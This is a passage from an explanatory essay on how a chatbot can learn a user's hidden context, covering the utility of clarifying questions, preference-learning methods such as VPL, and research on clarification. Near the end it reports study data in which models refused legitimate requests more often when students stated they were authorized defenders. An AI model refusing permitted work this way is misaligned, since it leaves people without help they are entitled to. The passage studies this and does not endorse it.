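Under all the rules so far, the chatbot gives every user the same reply, even though users need different ones. If it knew each user's health, it could give Direct to users in ordinary and sensitive contexts and Decline to users in danger. Mean utility would then be 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9, compared with 5.9 for Direct alone. A question that reveals the context is therefore worth up to 4 points per user, even to an agent that cares only about the mean. That is nearly 17 times the 0.24 points of mean utility lost by switching from Direct to Cautious.

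Other rules put a different value on the same question:

| Rule | Best score without asking | Score when the context is known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.9 | 9.9 | 4 |
| 10% tail average | 2.6 | 9 | 6.4 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case agent would not give up any utility to ask about the context, because refusing everyone already gives it the best score it can get. Once the agent knows the context, though, each reply has only one possible utility, so every rule ranks the replies the same way.

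Users' answers can be useful even if some are wrong. Suppose one in ten users with liver disease don't know they have it and say they are healthy. These users receive Direct, and mean utility falls from 9.9 to 9.5. The 10 percent tail average falls further, from 9 to 5, but is still well above the 2.6 for giving everyone Cautious.

An agent can also infer the context from a user's earlier choices. Suppose that users know which reply suits them but pick the wrong one 5 percent of the time. A user who picks Cautious over Direct once has a 16 percent chance of being in danger, up from 1 percent, and Cautious becomes the reply with the highest mean. After a second such choice the chance is 78 percent, and the agent should decline. A few choices can be enough if they are relevant to the context, but choices between film reviews would not help the agent infer the condition of a user's liver.

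Variational preference learning (VPL) does this with neural networks. One network summarizes a user's comparisons as a list of numbers, which stands in for the hidden context. A second network scores each reply based on the reply itself and that summary. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the second network sometimes scores replies without using the summary. On a simple dataset about pets, the summaries separated two kinds of user. On more varied conversations with two or four kinds of user, the summaries overlapped and VPL behaved like a single reward model.

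Kim and Kim blame the failure on noisy, sparse comparisons and a scoring network that can fit the data well enough without the summary. To detect it, they created an artificial opposite of each real user by swapping the chosen and rejected replies. A working network gave the two users opposite summaries, while a failed one gave them nearly the same summary. They then trained the network to produce opposite summaries, and report that this made the failure less common and improved predictions of preferences. Without the test, a designer might believe that a system had learned about minorities when it had learned only the average.

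VPL also requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) proposes a method for anonymous comparisons, and points out that VPL requires a fixed number of answers from each new user before it can adapt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward from a few examples in its input. *P-GenRM* (2026) notes that VPL can choose the questions that narrow down the user's context fastest, which matters when users tire of answering questions.

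Asking the user directly is simpler, but *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models rarely ask for clarification even when they recognize that a question is ambiguous. Telling them to ask may not be enough. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, models were slightly worse at separating safe from unsafe requests when prompts stressed clarification than when prompts stressed answering. But that measure is biased against asking, because it counts a clarifying question about a dangerous request as a failure to refuse and leaves out what the model would do after the user replied.

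*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) avoids the extra exchange by training models to list the possible meanings of a request and answer each one. The training rewards covering all the valid answers when a request is ambiguous and penalizes unnecessary alternatives when it isn't. In tests on conversational questions and on translating language into formal queries, the models covered more valid answers than the methods they were compared with. A chatbot could likewise answer the painkiller question by giving a dose for healthy adults and warning people with liver disease not to take the drug. Users who know their condition could then pick the right advice without disclosing it.

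### When the context stays hidden

Some contexts are unknown to everyone involved. A user with undiagnosed liver disease can't report it, and the agent can't learn about an undiscovered side effect by asking users. In other cases the user knows the context but has a reason to lie. An attacker can claim to be a defender, so the agent can't tell from the claim alone which of them it is serving.

Learning the context raises utility only if the agent uses it correctly, and models may not. In Campbell and colleagues' data, models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they were authorized or on the defending team, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest. The students may have added such statements to more suspicious-looking requests, but removing the statements from the same tasks lowered the refusal rate to 13.7 percent. The models seem to have treated an honest explanation as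 a sign of deception. Kempermann and colleagues likewise found that adding personal facts to a prompt didn't fully close the safety gap for vulnerable users.

Campbell and colleagues point out that an autonomous agent responding to a break-in may have nobody to ask mid-task, and can't rely on a person to rephrase a request that another model refuses. The designer would have to supply the context beforehand, for example through permissions that the agent can verify. If there may be time for only one reply, the chatbot can give Cautious and ask about liver disease in the same message, so a user who never answers still has the lower dose and the advice to see a pharmacist.
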